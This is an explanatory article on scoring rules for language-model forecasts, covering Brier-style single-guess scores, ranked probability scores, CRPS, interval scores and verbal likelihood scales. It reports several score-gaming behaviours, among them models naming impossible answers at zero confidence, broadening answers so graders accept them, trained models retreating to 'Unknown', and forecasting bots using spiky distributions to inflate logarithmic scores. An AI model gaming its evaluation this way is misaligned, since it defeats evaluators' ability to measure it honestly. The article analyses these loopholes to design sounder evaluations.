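Chandak and colleagues apply the same score to a single guess, so a wrong guess with stated confidence c scores −c². If the guess has a true probability q, the expected score is q² − (c − q)². This is highest when c = q, where it equals q², so the best strategy is to guess the most likely outcome and state its true probability.

They derive the rule from the ordinary Brier score by assuming that the forecaster gives every other answer a probability of zero. They concede in a footnote that this is technically incorrect, since a forecaster may have other candidates in mind. The assumption doesn't distort the incentives, but a model gets no credit for identifying the second most likely answer.

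One of the paper's examples applies the rule to a model in training. The model was asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025, and the correct answer was India. Before training, it answered South Korea with a probability of 0.85 and scored −0.72. Partway through, it gave the same answer with a probability of 0.60 and scored −0.36. Later it answered China with a probability of 0.30 and scored −0.09. All three answers were wrong, but the last received only a small penalty because its probability was low.

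In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) use the same rule in a different form. A model gets one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and in both cases loses the squared error of its stated confidence. With the squared error alone, a model could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving an answer "certain to be wrong" and stating zero confidence in it. They prove that the point for being right removes this incentive.

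With the full-point bonus, naming A has an expected score of 0.25, while naming an impossible outcome at zero confidence scores 0. With a half-point bonus, both would have an expected score of 0.

Damani and colleagues also show that the logarithmic score can't replace the squared error. Suppose a model gets one point for a right answer, plus the logarithm of the probability it gave to being right or wrong, whichever happened. An honest guess at A then has an expected score of 0.50 − 0.69, or −0.19, while a nonsense answer at zero confidence scores 0. The model would need to be about 65% sure of its answer before an honest guess scored higher than nonsense.

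### Scores that reward a bad guess

If a score based on squared error adds no point for a correct answer, a model that names an outcome and honestly gives it probability q has an expected loss of q(1 − q). This loss is highest at 50% and falls toward zero on either side, so naming D (0.09) beats naming A (0.25) in the running example. On an open-ended question, a model can get a perfect loss of 0 by inventing a name and giving it zero confidence.

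The "reduced" rule that Chi and colleagues use is of this kind, but the full definition of their benchmark, WorldReasoner, limits its effect. The rule applies only to the multiple-choice questions, which are 46 of the 345. The 238 yes-or-no questions use the ordinary Brier score on the probability of "yes". The problem can't arise there, because "no, 10%" and "yes, 90%" are the same forecast. Under the definition, the selected option should also be the one with the highest confidence. The program can't check this because it records only that option and its confidence, but the benchmark's main measure is accuracy.

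*ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of language models' confidence on four-option questions, also averages the squared error on the chosen answer. Its baseline is random guessing at 25% confidence, which has an expected loss of 0.1875. A calibrated model that assigns its answer a 50% probability has a worse expected loss, 0.25. To beat the baseline, it must assign its answer a probability above 75%.

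The same benchmark scores a refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence instead of leaving it out. But under this loss, a model that is between 25% and 75% sure does better on average by refusing.

Readers can often correct such results without new data by subtracting a model's average loss from its accuracy. If both figures cover the same questions, the difference is the model's average score under the rule that Chandak and colleagues use. The random guesser then gets 0.25 − 0.1875, or 0.0625, and the model that is 50% sure gets 0.25.

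A list of guesses can have the same weakness. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) averages the squared error over a fixed number of named answers, but adds no penalty when the true answer is missing. With three answers in the running example, the honest list A, B, C has an expected loss of 0.188, while the honest list B, C, D, which omits the favorite, does better at 0.135. In training, the paper also gives a point for every right answer, which puts the first list back ahead, with 0.71 against 0.37. The published error averages don't include those points, so a reader should check them against the share of right answers.

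### When a broad answer counts as one outcome

An open-ended score also depends on what counts as a match. Suppose the model in the running example gives "A or B" as a single answer with probability 0.75, C with 0.15 and D with 0.10. If the grader accepts "A or B" whenever either one wins, the expected FutureSim score rises from 0.345 to 0.595, even though the model's underlying probabilities haven't changed. If the grader accepted "one of the four candidates", the score would be a perfect 1.

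Merging two outcomes with probabilities a and b changes their contribution from a² + b² to (a + b)², a gain of 2ab, which is never negative. A model that can choose its own level of detail therefore does best by giving the broadest answer the grader will accept. Rewarding honest probabilities doesn't prevent this, because a + b is the model's honest probability for "A or B". The evaluator has to fix the boundaries of the outcomes in the question.

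If the question includes "Name one person", the grader can reject "A or B" whoever wins. A model that puts 0.75 on that answer then loses 0.5625 points every time, and it does best by dividing the probability between A and B. A question about a place should require a city, because a model can otherwise score higher by naming the country. For example, a model that gives Geneva 0.30 and Zurich 0.20 as the site of a summit has an expected score of 0.13 from those two answers, but it would have 0.25 from "Switzerland" at 0.50.

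Chandak and colleagues give each question an accepted answer format, such as the full name of a person or the name of an Australian state. For their test set, they also rejected questions with more than one correct answer, for example a question asking which company invested in a firm in a month when several companies did.

Goel and colleagues put a similar rule in the grader's instructions. An answer vaguer than the recorded truth doesn't match, so "a goalkeeper" fails when the truth is David Raya. The rule can discourage broad answers even if the grader sometimes fails to apply it. In the running example, a model that can give only one guess would gain from answering "A or B" only if the grader accepted that answer in more than two-thirds of the cases where A or B won.

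The instructions also accept answers that are more specific than the recorded truth. This makes sense when the forecast is "David Raya" and the recorded answer is "Raya", but it can give credit for false details. If the recorded answer is only "March", a forecast of 3 March would match even if the event happened on the 9th. Specifying the level of detail in the question solves this problem too.

### Duplicates and leftover probability

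If a model lists the same outcome under two names, the evaluator should combine the entries and add their probabilities before scoring. Suppose a model assigns A a 50% chance overall, split as 0.25 under a short name and 0.25 under the full name. If the entries are combined and the 50% is accurate, the expected score is 0.25. If the program keeps them separate and marks both as true when A wins, the score is −0.125 whether or not A wins.

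Goel and colleagues use a language model to group matching answers before scoring. They instruct it to match a new answer to an earlier one if the new answer means the same thing or is more specific, but not if it is vaguer. The grouping can therefore depend on the order of the list. "Spain" followed by "Madrid" would form one group, but the reverse order would form two.

The probabilities may add up to less than 1, with the remainder covering every outcome the model didn't name. Leaving probability unassigned isn't penalized, but putting it on "other" lowers the score, because Goel and colleagues ban placeholders and the grader never accepts them. In the running example, A at 0.50 and B at 0.25 have an expected score of 0.3125, which falls to 0.25 if the model puts the remaining 0.25 on "other". Accepting "other" whenever the true answer was missing would be worse, since a model could get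 a perfect score by naming nobody and putting all its probability on "other".

Models may fail to leave enough probability unassigned. Puri and colleagues trained a small model to give three answers, with confidences, to questions with some of the necessary information removed. The right answer was among the three on only about 27% of questions, so the total confidence should usually have been well below 1. But the model's confidences tended to add up to 1, and training didn't correct this. The average gap between its total confidence and how often the three answers included the right one was 44 percentage points.

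Scaling the probabilities up to total 1 lowers the score a lot on hard questions. If a model names three outcomes that each have a 10% chance, reporting 0.10 for each gives an expected score of 0.03, while reporting one-third for each gives −0.13. A prompt should state that the total may be less than 1, and ideally include an example.

A forecast should put some probability on nothing happening. Goel and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4 Pro often gave answers such as "no new appointment", which lowered its score. Their questions come from articles that contain the answer, so an appointment question usually exists because someone got the job. A model that gives "no appointment" a reasonable 30% will lose points on nearly every such question. The evaluator should either tell models to assume that the event takes place or include questions about expected events that didn't happen.

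### Declining to answer

Goel and colleagues give an unanswered question a score of 0 and keep it in the average. An honest answer has a positive expected score as long as the model can name something with a real chance of happening, so declining doesn't help a well-calibrated model. A badly calibrated model may score higher by declining. Qwen3.6 Plus made forecasts on only 36.7% of the questions, while the other models answered all of them.

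However, the incentive to make an unlikely guess is weak, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of only 0.01. Chandak and colleagues found that a model trained on their single-guess score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. Adding an extra point for a right answer during training cut this to about 4%. To see a model's best guess on hard questions, an evaluator should ask for one every time and report accuracy next to the score.

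When a question has fixed options, an unusable forecast can be given a different default. *Forecast-Dojo* replaces it with equal probabilities on all the options, which scores 0.25 on the FutureSim scale when there are four options. This doesn't work for an open-ended question, because the evaluator has no list of options to spread the probability over.

### Grading errors

Answer matching is accurate enough for most comparisons, but its errors have uneven effects. Chandak and colleagues checked two grading models by hand on answers to 207 questions. The two graders agreed with each other on about 97% of the answers, and the researchers agreed with their grades more than 95% of the time. They used one grader in training and the other in testing, in case the trained model had learned to exploit the training grader.

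On hard questions, wrongly accepted answers outnumber wrongly rejected ones. If a grader makes mistakes on 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, a model that is 25% accurate will appear to be 27.5% accurate. Each mistake also changes the score by twice the probability the model gave the answer. For example, a wrong answer given a probability of 0.75 should score −0.56, but it scores 0.94 if the grader accepts it. Answers with high probabilities are therefore the most worth checking by hand.

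Longer lists give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If the grader accepts 1% of wrong answers, a list of five wrong answers has about a 5% chance of a false match. An evaluator should check every question where the grader accepts two different answers, because the formula assumes that only one can be true.

### "Plausible" lists without probabilities

When a model lists outcomes without probabilities, the simplest remedy is to ask for a probability for each one. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) prompts the model for a set number of most likely answers, each with a confidence between 0 and 1 to two decimal places. For a forecasting question with one true outcome, the prompt should also require the confidences to sum to at most 1. If several outcomes can be true, that limit doesn't apply, and the evaluator should score each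 answer as a separate yes-or-no forecast.

Sometimes an evaluator has only existing lists and can't query the model again. If the prompt defined "plausible" with a threshold, the evaluator can score each list as a set, without assigning probabilities, by applying a fixed penalty for each outcome listed. Without a threshold, it is safer to report the hit rate and average list length than to invent probabilities.

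Dividing the probability equally among the listed outcomes treats the list as certain to contain the true outcome. A list of m outcomes scores 1/m if it contains the true outcome and −1/m if it doesn't. In the running example, the expected score is 0 for A alone, 0.25 for A and B, and 0.27 for A, B and C. The model would therefore get a higher expected score by listing all three than by naming only the most likely outcome.

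A fairer conversion uses the model's record on earlier questions with the same prompt. If its two-item lists included the correct outcome 75% of the time, each item gets 0.375 and the remaining 0.25 stays unassigned. The list "A and B" then has an expected score of 0.281, compared with 0.3125 if the model had given its own probabilities for A and B.

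## Scoring forecasts on an ordered scale

In early 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus asked language-model bots where NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, would rank March 2026 among the warmest Marches on record. The four buckets were warmest, 2nd–3rd, 4th–10th and outside the top ten, and the answer was 2nd–3rd. A bot that favored "warmest" was closer than one that favored "outside the top ten", but neither got credit for closeness. Metaculus compares forecasters by their logarithmic scores (*FutureEval Spring Results*, 2026). Like the Brier score, the logarithmic score ignores the order of the buckets. The ranked probability score (RPS) takes that order into account.

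### One penalty for each boundary

Edward Epstein, a meteorologist, proposed the RPS in 1969. It is calculated at the boundaries between buckets, in three steps:

1. At each boundary, add up the forecast probabilities of all the buckets before it.
2. Subtract 1 if the true outcome lies before the boundary, or 0 if it lies after.
3. Square the result, and add up the squares over all the boundaries. Lower is better.

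Suppose March had ranked seventh, which is in the third bucket, and two forecasters had each given that bucket 0.30. One put the remaining 0.70 on "2nd–3rd", and the other put it on "warmest". Both forecasts have a Brier score of 0.98, but their RPS differs.

| Boundary | Correct total | Total with 0.70 on 2nd–3rd | Squared error | Total with 0.70 on "warmest" | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
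| After "warmest" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| After 2nd–3rd | 0 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| After 4th–10th | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| RPS | | | 0.49 | | 0.98 |

Each row of the table is a yes-or-no forecast, such as "Will March be in the top three?", scored with the yes-or-no version of the Brier score. *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score* (2026) therefore describes the RPS as the Brier score applied to cumulative probabilities. With only two outcomes there is one boundary, so the two scores are identical. Guan and Tung (2026), in *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes*, use this fact to score video-game matches that can only end in a win or a loss.

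The RPS is strictly proper for the same reason. An honest forecast gives the best expected Brier score at every boundary, so it also gives the best expected total. Any dishonest forecast gets at least one cumulative probability wrong, which raises the expected score by the sum of the squared errors in those probabilities.

### The case against rewarding near misses

The main dispute about the RPS concerns football, where a draw lies between a home win and an away win. Constantinou and Fenton (2012), in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules for assessing probabilistic football forecasting models*, recommended the RPS based on five invented matches. In the most contentious one, the home team won. One forecast gave 0.57 to a home win, 0.33 to a draw and 0.10 to an away win, and the other gave 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. They preferred the first, although it gave less probability to the actual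 result, because they considered it "more indicative of a home win". The RPS also favours the first, with a score of 0.195 against 0.200 (lower is better).

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, rejects this reasoning. He points out that if the first forecast had moved just 0.03 from the draw to the away win, the second forecast would have had the better RPS. (The RPS formula printed in the paper squares each difference before adding them up, which gives a different score.)

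A starker example has three buckets, with the truth in the first:

| Forecast | RPS | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.60, 0 | 0.36 | 0.72 | −0.92 |
| 0.50, 0, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |

The first forecast has the better RPS even though it gave the true outcome less probability and favored a wrong one. Wheatcroft argues that a score should depend only on the probability given to the actual outcome, a property called locality. We learn almost nothing from a home win about how likely a draw had been, so he sees no basis for rewarding a forecaster for the probability they gave to a draw. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) criticizes the Brier score for a similar reason, since it also depends on how a forecaster divided probability among the outcomes that didn't happen. With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic score is the only proper score that is local,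 apart from changes of scale.

Wheatcroft also ran two simulations to see how quickly each score identifies a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. In one, he took each pair of forecasts from the five invented matches and drew each result from one of the two, chosen at random each time. The perfect forecaster always gave the forecast that had generated the result, and the imperfect one always gave the other. The logarithmic score generally ranked the perfect forecaster higher more often than the RPS did. The gap was widest for a match in which both forecasts gave a 0.60 chance of a home win but swapped the chances of a draw and an away win (0.25 and 0.15).

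Both forecasts gave a home win in that match the same probability, so a home win is no evidence for either. But whenever the home team wins, the RPS favors the forecast that gave a draw the higher probability by 0.04, which adds noise to the comparison.

The other simulation used probabilities from bookmakers' odds on 39,343 English matches. Wheatcroft treated one match's probabilities as the truth, generated a result from them, and used a similar set from another match as the imperfect forecast. When the two sets differed by less than 0.025 per outcome on average, the logarithmic score did best, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. With larger differences allowed, the Brier score and RPS did about equally well, and the logarithmic score still tended to do better.

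The logarithmic score was almost certain to win this comparison. The forecaster with the better total logarithmic score is the one whose probabilities made the observed results more likely. If one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, and each is equally likely to be that one, the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no other way of comparing them picks the right forecaster more often. In practice every forecaster is imperfect, and Wheatcroft largely leaves which imperfect forecasts to prefer to future work.

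### When nearness matters

The choice between imperfect forecasts depends on how much each error harms the user. Suppose a hospital groups possible flu patient numbers into four buckets: fewer than 50, 50 to 99, 100 to 149, and 150 or more. If it prepares for the third bucket and the fourth occurs, it will be short of some beds. If it prepares for the first instead, it may have to turn patients away. The RPS suits this case because each boundary corresponds to a decision whether to open another ward.

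A gambler who bets on a home win loses the same stake after a draw as after an away win, even though a draw is closer to a home win. But Constantinou and Fenton pointed out that someone betting against an away win would care only about the combined probability of a home win and a draw. Wheatcroft replied that an evaluator should then score that yes-or-no forecast separately. This is good advice when only one boundary matters, but when several do, adding up their separate scores gives the RPS.

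Many researchers report the RPS alongside scores that ignore the order of the outcomes. *Does a Structural Model Add Anything to the Closing Price?* (2026), a study of Italian football, uses the RPS as its main measure and also reports the logarithmic and Brier scores. *A Probabilistic Model for Predicting Shot Success in Football* (2021), which Wheatcroft co-wrote, reports both the RPS and the logarithmic score for match results. In business forecasting, Tichy makes "a plea" for the RPS in *Reply to the Commentaries* (2024). An evaluator who reports both kinds of score should still name the main one in advance.

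### How the buckets affect the score

The RPS counts the bucket boundaries between forecast and outcome, regardless of the actual distance between them. In the March question, a forecaster who was sure of 3rd place when the answer was 4th would score 1 for being one boundary off. A forecaster who was sure of 4th when the answer was 10th would get a perfect 0. Even larger errors go unpenalized in the open-ended last bucket, which contains both 11th and 100th place.

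An evaluator can reduce this problem by putting boundaries where the user's decision would change, or by giving some boundaries more weight. If the user cares most about whether March sets a record, the evaluator could count the squared error at the record boundary three times. The score stays strictly proper as long as every weight is positive and fixed in advance.

The score also depends on the number of buckets. Many researchers divide the RPS by the number of boundaries to keep it between 0 and 1, as *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (2023) does. In the worked example, this turns 0.49 into 0.163. If the evaluator then splits "outside the top ten" into "11th–50th" and "below 50th", the new boundary adds no error, because the forecaster gave neither bucket any probability. But the divisor rises from 3 to 4, so the score improves to 0.123. Dividing the Brier score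 by the number of outcomes, as Yang and colleagues do, has the same effect. Without division, however, questions with many buckets tend to dominate an average.

A good raw score may also mean only that one bucket was very likely from the start. If three buckets have base rates of 5%, 90% and 5%, a forecaster who always reports those figures has an expected unnormalized RPS of 0.095. With three equally likely buckets, the same strategy gives 0.444. Evaluators can make questions more informative by choosing buckets with similar base rates, but they should report skill against a baseline either way.

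The March question shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose a bot gave the four buckets 0.10, 0.50, 0.35 and 0.05. With the true answer of 2nd–3rd, its RPS is 0.173. A baseline of 0.25 for each bucket scores 0.375, so the bot's skill score is 0.54. NOAA's record covers about 175 years, so a baseline that treats every rank as equally likely puts 94% on "outside the top ten". That baseline scores 1.86, which raises the bot's skill score to 0.91. Because the climate has warmed, a forecaster needs very little skill to beat this baseline. A fairer one would use the rank each recent March held when it was new.

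Bucket widths may also differ from their description. *Beyond the Score*, the study of automated essay marking, divides a 40-point exam scale into three bands that it describes as equal in width, but they cover 18, 12 and 10 points. On another exam with three bands, one of its models was right 77% of the time, compared with 54% on an 11-point scale. The essays were different, which may explain some of the gap, but random guessing would also be right more often with three bands (33%) than with eleven scores (9%).

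### When the answer is a single bucket

If a model names one bucket and gives no probabilities, the evaluator can treat the answer as a 100% forecast for that bucket. The RPS is then the number of boundaries between the named bucket and the true one. This score is consistent with the directive "name the bucket that contains your median". That bucket is the first one at which the running total of probability reaches 50%.

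The bucket that contains the median may not be the most likely one. Suppose a model gives four ordered buckets probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15. The first bucket is the most likely, but the median lies in the second, where the running total rises from 0.40 to 0.65, passing 0.5.

| Bucket named | Chance of being exactly right | Expected distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 1.10 buckets |
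| Second | 25% | 0.90 buckets |
| Third | 20% | 1.20 buckets |
| Fourth | 15% | 1.90 buckets |

A model should name the first bucket if it is scored on exact matches and the second if it is scored on distance. If the evaluator asks only for "the best bucket" without stating the scoring rule, the score will partly measure how the model interpreted the instruction.

Single-bucket answers also shouldn't share an RPS ranking with full distributions. In the example, reporting all four probabilities gives an expected RPS of 0.595, while naming only the median bucket gives 0.90. Two models that assign the same probabilities would therefore get very different scores if they answered in different formats. *From Score Matrices to Football-Aware Match-State Simulation* (2026) avoids this mistake when evaluating a football system that uses a language model. Some versions of the system only rank the possible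 results, so the paper reports the RPS only for the version that produces probabilities. According to the paper, inventing probabilities from the ranking would not give valid proper scores.

### From buckets to numbers

As the buckets for a numerical question get narrower, the RPS, with each boundary weighted by the width of its bucket, approaches the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). The CRPS is the area under the squared difference between the forecast's cumulative probability and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the true value. It has the same units as the quantity being forecast. *exdqlm* (2026), a paper on forecasting software, notes that the CRPS equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

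The CRPS can also be calculated from a list of possible values. It equals their average distance from the truth, minus half the average distance between two values drawn at random from the list, with replacement. For example, Metaculus asked for the average US gasoline price in April 2026, which turned out to be $4.103 a gallon. A forecast that gave equal chances to $3.90 and $4.30 would be off by $0.20 on average. Two random draws from it also differ by $0.20 on average, so the CRPS is $0.20 − $0.10, or $0.10. A single forecast of $4.00 would score about the same, $0.103.

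This method works for a language model that gives a different number each time it is asked. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) took ten samples per question and found that three language models had a lower CRPS than three models built for numerical series. But only the language models could read relevant text, so the result doesn't show which group estimates its own uncertainty better.

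Another method is to ask for quantiles, the values that the outcome has a stated chance of falling below. Each quantile has its own penalty, the quantile loss, and the CRPS is twice the average loss over all levels from 0 to 1. Researchers use a limited number of levels, which can shift the result. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) averages the loss over nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9. For a calibrated bell-curve forecast, leaving out the tails makes the average about 9% too high, because the expected loss is smallest there, although the paper states that it makes the CRPS slightly too low. CRPS figures from different sets of levels are therefore not comparable.

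*WhatIf-Bench* (2026) has a larger mismatch. Its specialized forecasting models give nine quantiles, but its language models give only the median, because asking them for many quantiles caused formatting errors that persisted after retries. The paper acknowledges that this puts the language models at a disadvantage. If both kinds of model forecast the same bell curve, the loss at the median alone would be about 29% higher than the average loss over the nine quantiles. Comparing every model on its median would remove that disadvantage.

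The logarithmic score of a numeric forecast depends on the probability density at the true value, so a forecaster can sometimes improve the score without knowing more about the quantity. For quantities that must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft that Airbus delivers in a month, some Metaculus bots put narrow spikes of probability on the integers and none in between. Squeezing each integer's probability into a tenth of the space multiplies the density there by ten, which improves the logarithmic score by 2.3. Human forecasters couldn't easily do the same, because they had to draw their forecasts on a screen. Metaculus calls these "porcupine" distributions and responded by converting such questions to a list of separate outcomes. The CRPS would hardly have changed, because the spikes barely affect the cumulative probabilities. However, *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020),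 which argues for local scores, gives an example where the CRPS ranks forecasts in a way the paper calls "unfortunate".

Forecasts should be compared with the actual outcome, whatever the formula. In *Introducing FORECAST* (2025), Yuan, Ding and Vlachos instead compare a model's forecast with a bell curve centered on the true value, whose width depends on how much probability the Metaculus crowd had given to that value. Ordinary CRPS would give a perfect score to a model that was certain of the right number, but this version penalizes the model for being more confident than the crowd.

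### The interval score

People often find a range easier to give than a full distribution. The interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, is the width of the range plus a penalty if the true value falls outside it. The penalty is the distance from the true value to the nearest end of the range, multiplied by 2/α, where α is the allowed chance of a miss. The multiplier is 10 for an 80% range (α = 0.20), 20 for a 90% range and 200 for a 99% range.

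The table scores four 80% ranges for the gasoline price, which was $4.103.

| Range | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 to $4.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| $3.80 to $4.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| $3.80 to $4.00 | 0.20 | 10 × 0.103 = 1.03 | 1.23 |
| $2.00 to $6.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |

*FinBench* (2026) uses this score for forecasts of financial returns. The score penalizes ranges that are too wide, which the paper calls "cowardice", and narrow ranges that miss, which it calls "recklessness".

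Raising the upper limit by one cent always adds one cent to the width, but saves ten cents of penalty if the price ends up above the range. This is worth doing as long as the chance of that is more than 10%, so the best upper limit leaves a 10% chance above it. The same reasoning applies to the lower limit, so the score matches the instruction "give a range with a 10% chance that the value is below it and a 10% chance that it is above". A request for "an 80% range" is less precise. If a model forecasts that a price might rise sharply but can't fall much, the shortest range with an 80% chance of being right will leave more than 10% above it, and the model will get a worse score for an answer that fits the request.

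### How well models state intervals

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked eleven models for 90% ranges on 1,000 numerical questions drawn from news articles. The models could search about 320,000 older articles. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked for 95% ranges on existing population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) used science-competition questions whose answers are powers of ten, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania.

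| Test | Models | Stated level | Share of ranges containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 11 | 90% | 61.5% to 79.1% |
| Hobor and colleagues | 11 | 95% | 9% to 44% |
| Epstein and colleagues | 3 smaller ones | 99% | About 65% on average |

The models in these tests date from early 2026 or before, and all were overconfident. Only Qin and Andriushchenko tested forecasts, and some of their questions may have been easier than real forecasting questions. The answers to two of the three examples they print were largely public before the questions' period began in September 2025. One was the death toll of an air crash in June 2025, and the other was a climate-finance pledge that governments made in 2024. Coverage could be lower on questions whose answers are still unknown.

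The best model tested was Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company. Most models covered more than 80% of true values between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

Qin and Andriushchenko calculate the interval score on logarithms so that large quantities don't dominate the average. This doesn't change which range is best, because taking logarithms of the values preserves their order, but it can't be used with zero or negative numbers. GPT-5.4 had an average score of 7.32 on this scale. A forecaster whose ranges always contained the truth would get the same score if the top of each range were about 1,500 times the bottom. Since GPT-5.4's ranges contained the truth 75% of the time, much of its score probably came from misses by a large factor.

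When the prompt didn't state a confidence level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2%, and its score worsened from 7.32 to 11.44. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar drop. But models respond too weakly to the level they are given. Epstein and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini's ranges contained the truth 63% of the time at a stated confidence level of 90%, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%. They suggest that a model considers only part of the range of values it has reason to think possible, and so neglects the extremes.

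The evidence on whether longer reasoning helps is mixed. In Qin and Andriushchenko's test, raising Claude Opus 4.5 from low to high reasoning effort increased its coverage from 65% to 73%, while GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort. Hobor and colleagues found that more effort widened the ranges without significantly improving coverage. Model size had a clearer effect in their test, with 42.6% coverage for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

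Adjusting the ranges with conformal prediction brought coverage close to its target in both studies that tried it. For GPT-4o mini's 99% ranges, it also cut the interval score from 238 to 109. But models also have trouble placing their ranges. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) asked eight models to predict how well algorithms would perform. Their ranges were 8 to 27 times as wide as the algorithms' true confidence intervals, but seven of the eight models had lower coverage than randomly chosen ranges. *OpenEstimate* (2025) found the estimates of six leading models about as informative as five data points.

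Combined forecasts may do better. In the Metaculus tournament, a team of ten bots scored slightly higher than a team of ten professional forecasters on numerical questions, but lower on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones. Only 27 questions were numerical, and Metaculus warns against relying on such small samples. Its system also rejects numerical forecasts that put almost no probability inside the allowed range, so the bots' worst answers never counted against them.

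## Turning likelihood words into numbers

When a forecaster writes "likely" instead of giving a numerical range, readers have to supply the numbers themselves, and they disagree. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, took this to mean a chance of about 65%. Collins, in *How likely is "likely"?*, recounts that when Kent asked members of the board responsible for such estimates, they gave figures from 20% to 80%.

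In 1964 Kent proposed a fixed scale with approximate margins in percentage points. "Almost certain" would mean 93% (±6), "probable" 75% (±12), "chances about even" 50% (±10), "probably not" 30% (±10), and "almost certainly not" 7% (±5). A scale like this is easier to follow if it stays close to what people already take the words to mean.

### What people take the words to mean

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collected the average probabilities that students, physicians, science writers and others assigned to 52 expressions in 20 studies. For most expressions, the averages varied only modestly from study to study. The exception was "possible", which meant distinctly different things to different people.

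As a rough rule, adding "very" to a likelihood word halves its distance from the nearer end of the scale, and adding a negative such as "un-" moves it to that halved distance from the other end. If "likely" is 70%, which is 30 points from certainty, then "very likely" is 85% and "unlikely" is 15%. "Likely" and "unlikely" then add up to 85%, so an evaluator can't get one by subtracting the other from 100%.

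Similar averages can hide large differences between individuals. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pools 21 articles published between 1967 and 2018, and cites one in which individual readings of "likely" ranged from 50% to 95%. For 29 of the 35 expressions covered, the studies also differed by more than chance would explain. Averaging also distorts the ends of the scale. "Impossible" averaged 7%, because nobody can answer below zero and every stray answer pulls the average up.

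The table below gives average readings of three common words. Most of the figures come from *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), which reports a survey of 924 members of the public, about half of them in Australia. It also cites the climate figures, which come from an earlier study by Budescu and colleagues. The last row is from *"Very Likely" Means "Uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which combines several older sets of ratings, including the pooled ones.

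| Readings | "Unlikely" | "Possible" | "Likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone (Wintle and colleagues) | 22% | Not asked | 75% |
| In sentences from intelligence reports (Wintle and colleagues) | 29% | Not asked | 73% |
| In sentences from climate reports (Budescu and colleagues) | 44% | Not asked | 54% |
| Combined older ratings (Duan and colleagues) | 20% | 46% | 66% |

The standard deviation of people's best estimates in the intelligence sentences was 13 points for "likely" and 21 for "unlikely". Some of these participants could see a definition, so the spread is probably wider among people without one.

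An average is close to meaningless for "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) puts the older human average at about 37%, but it describes people as splitting between readings near zero and near 50%, so few people mean 37%. An evaluator who controls the prompt should leave the word out.

### Base rates, severity and negative wording

How people read a likelihood word also depends on the event it describes. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, lists the event's perceived base rate as one explanation for this. A reader who knows that frost is common in January may take "likely" to mean 85% for a January frost but a lower number for a frost in May.

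The severity of an outcome can also affect what number people attach to a likelihood word, so values taken from weather forecasts may not suit forecasts of coups. Wintle and colleagues give the example of a probability of infection compared with a probability of death. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review that drew on 24 studies of how people interpret these words, reports mild and severe outcomes separately for this reason. The effect is hard to isolate because severe outcomes also tend to be rarer.

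People disagree more about what negative words mean than about positive ones, as the standard deviations above show. Negative words also tend to be more extreme. In *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz found that "unlikely" and other negatives were mostly further from 50% than their positive counterparts.

People may even take "unlikely" to mean that something won't happen at all. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, people most often connect the word with outcomes that have never occurred. For example, they take an "improbable" exam grade to be one that no student has received, rather than one that a few have.

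### Separate and nested ranges

Two official vocabularies of likelihood words are the obvious choices for a forecasting prompt. One is in ICD 203, a directive for US intelligence agencies, and the other is the scale used by the IPCC, the UN climate panel.

| ICD 203 term | Range | IPCC term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1 to 5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |
| Very unlikely | 5 to 20% | Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
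| Unlikely | 20 to 45% | Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45 to 55% | About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Likely | 55 to 80% | Likely | 66 to 100% |
| Very likely | 80 to 95% | Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Almost certain | 95 to 99% | Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |

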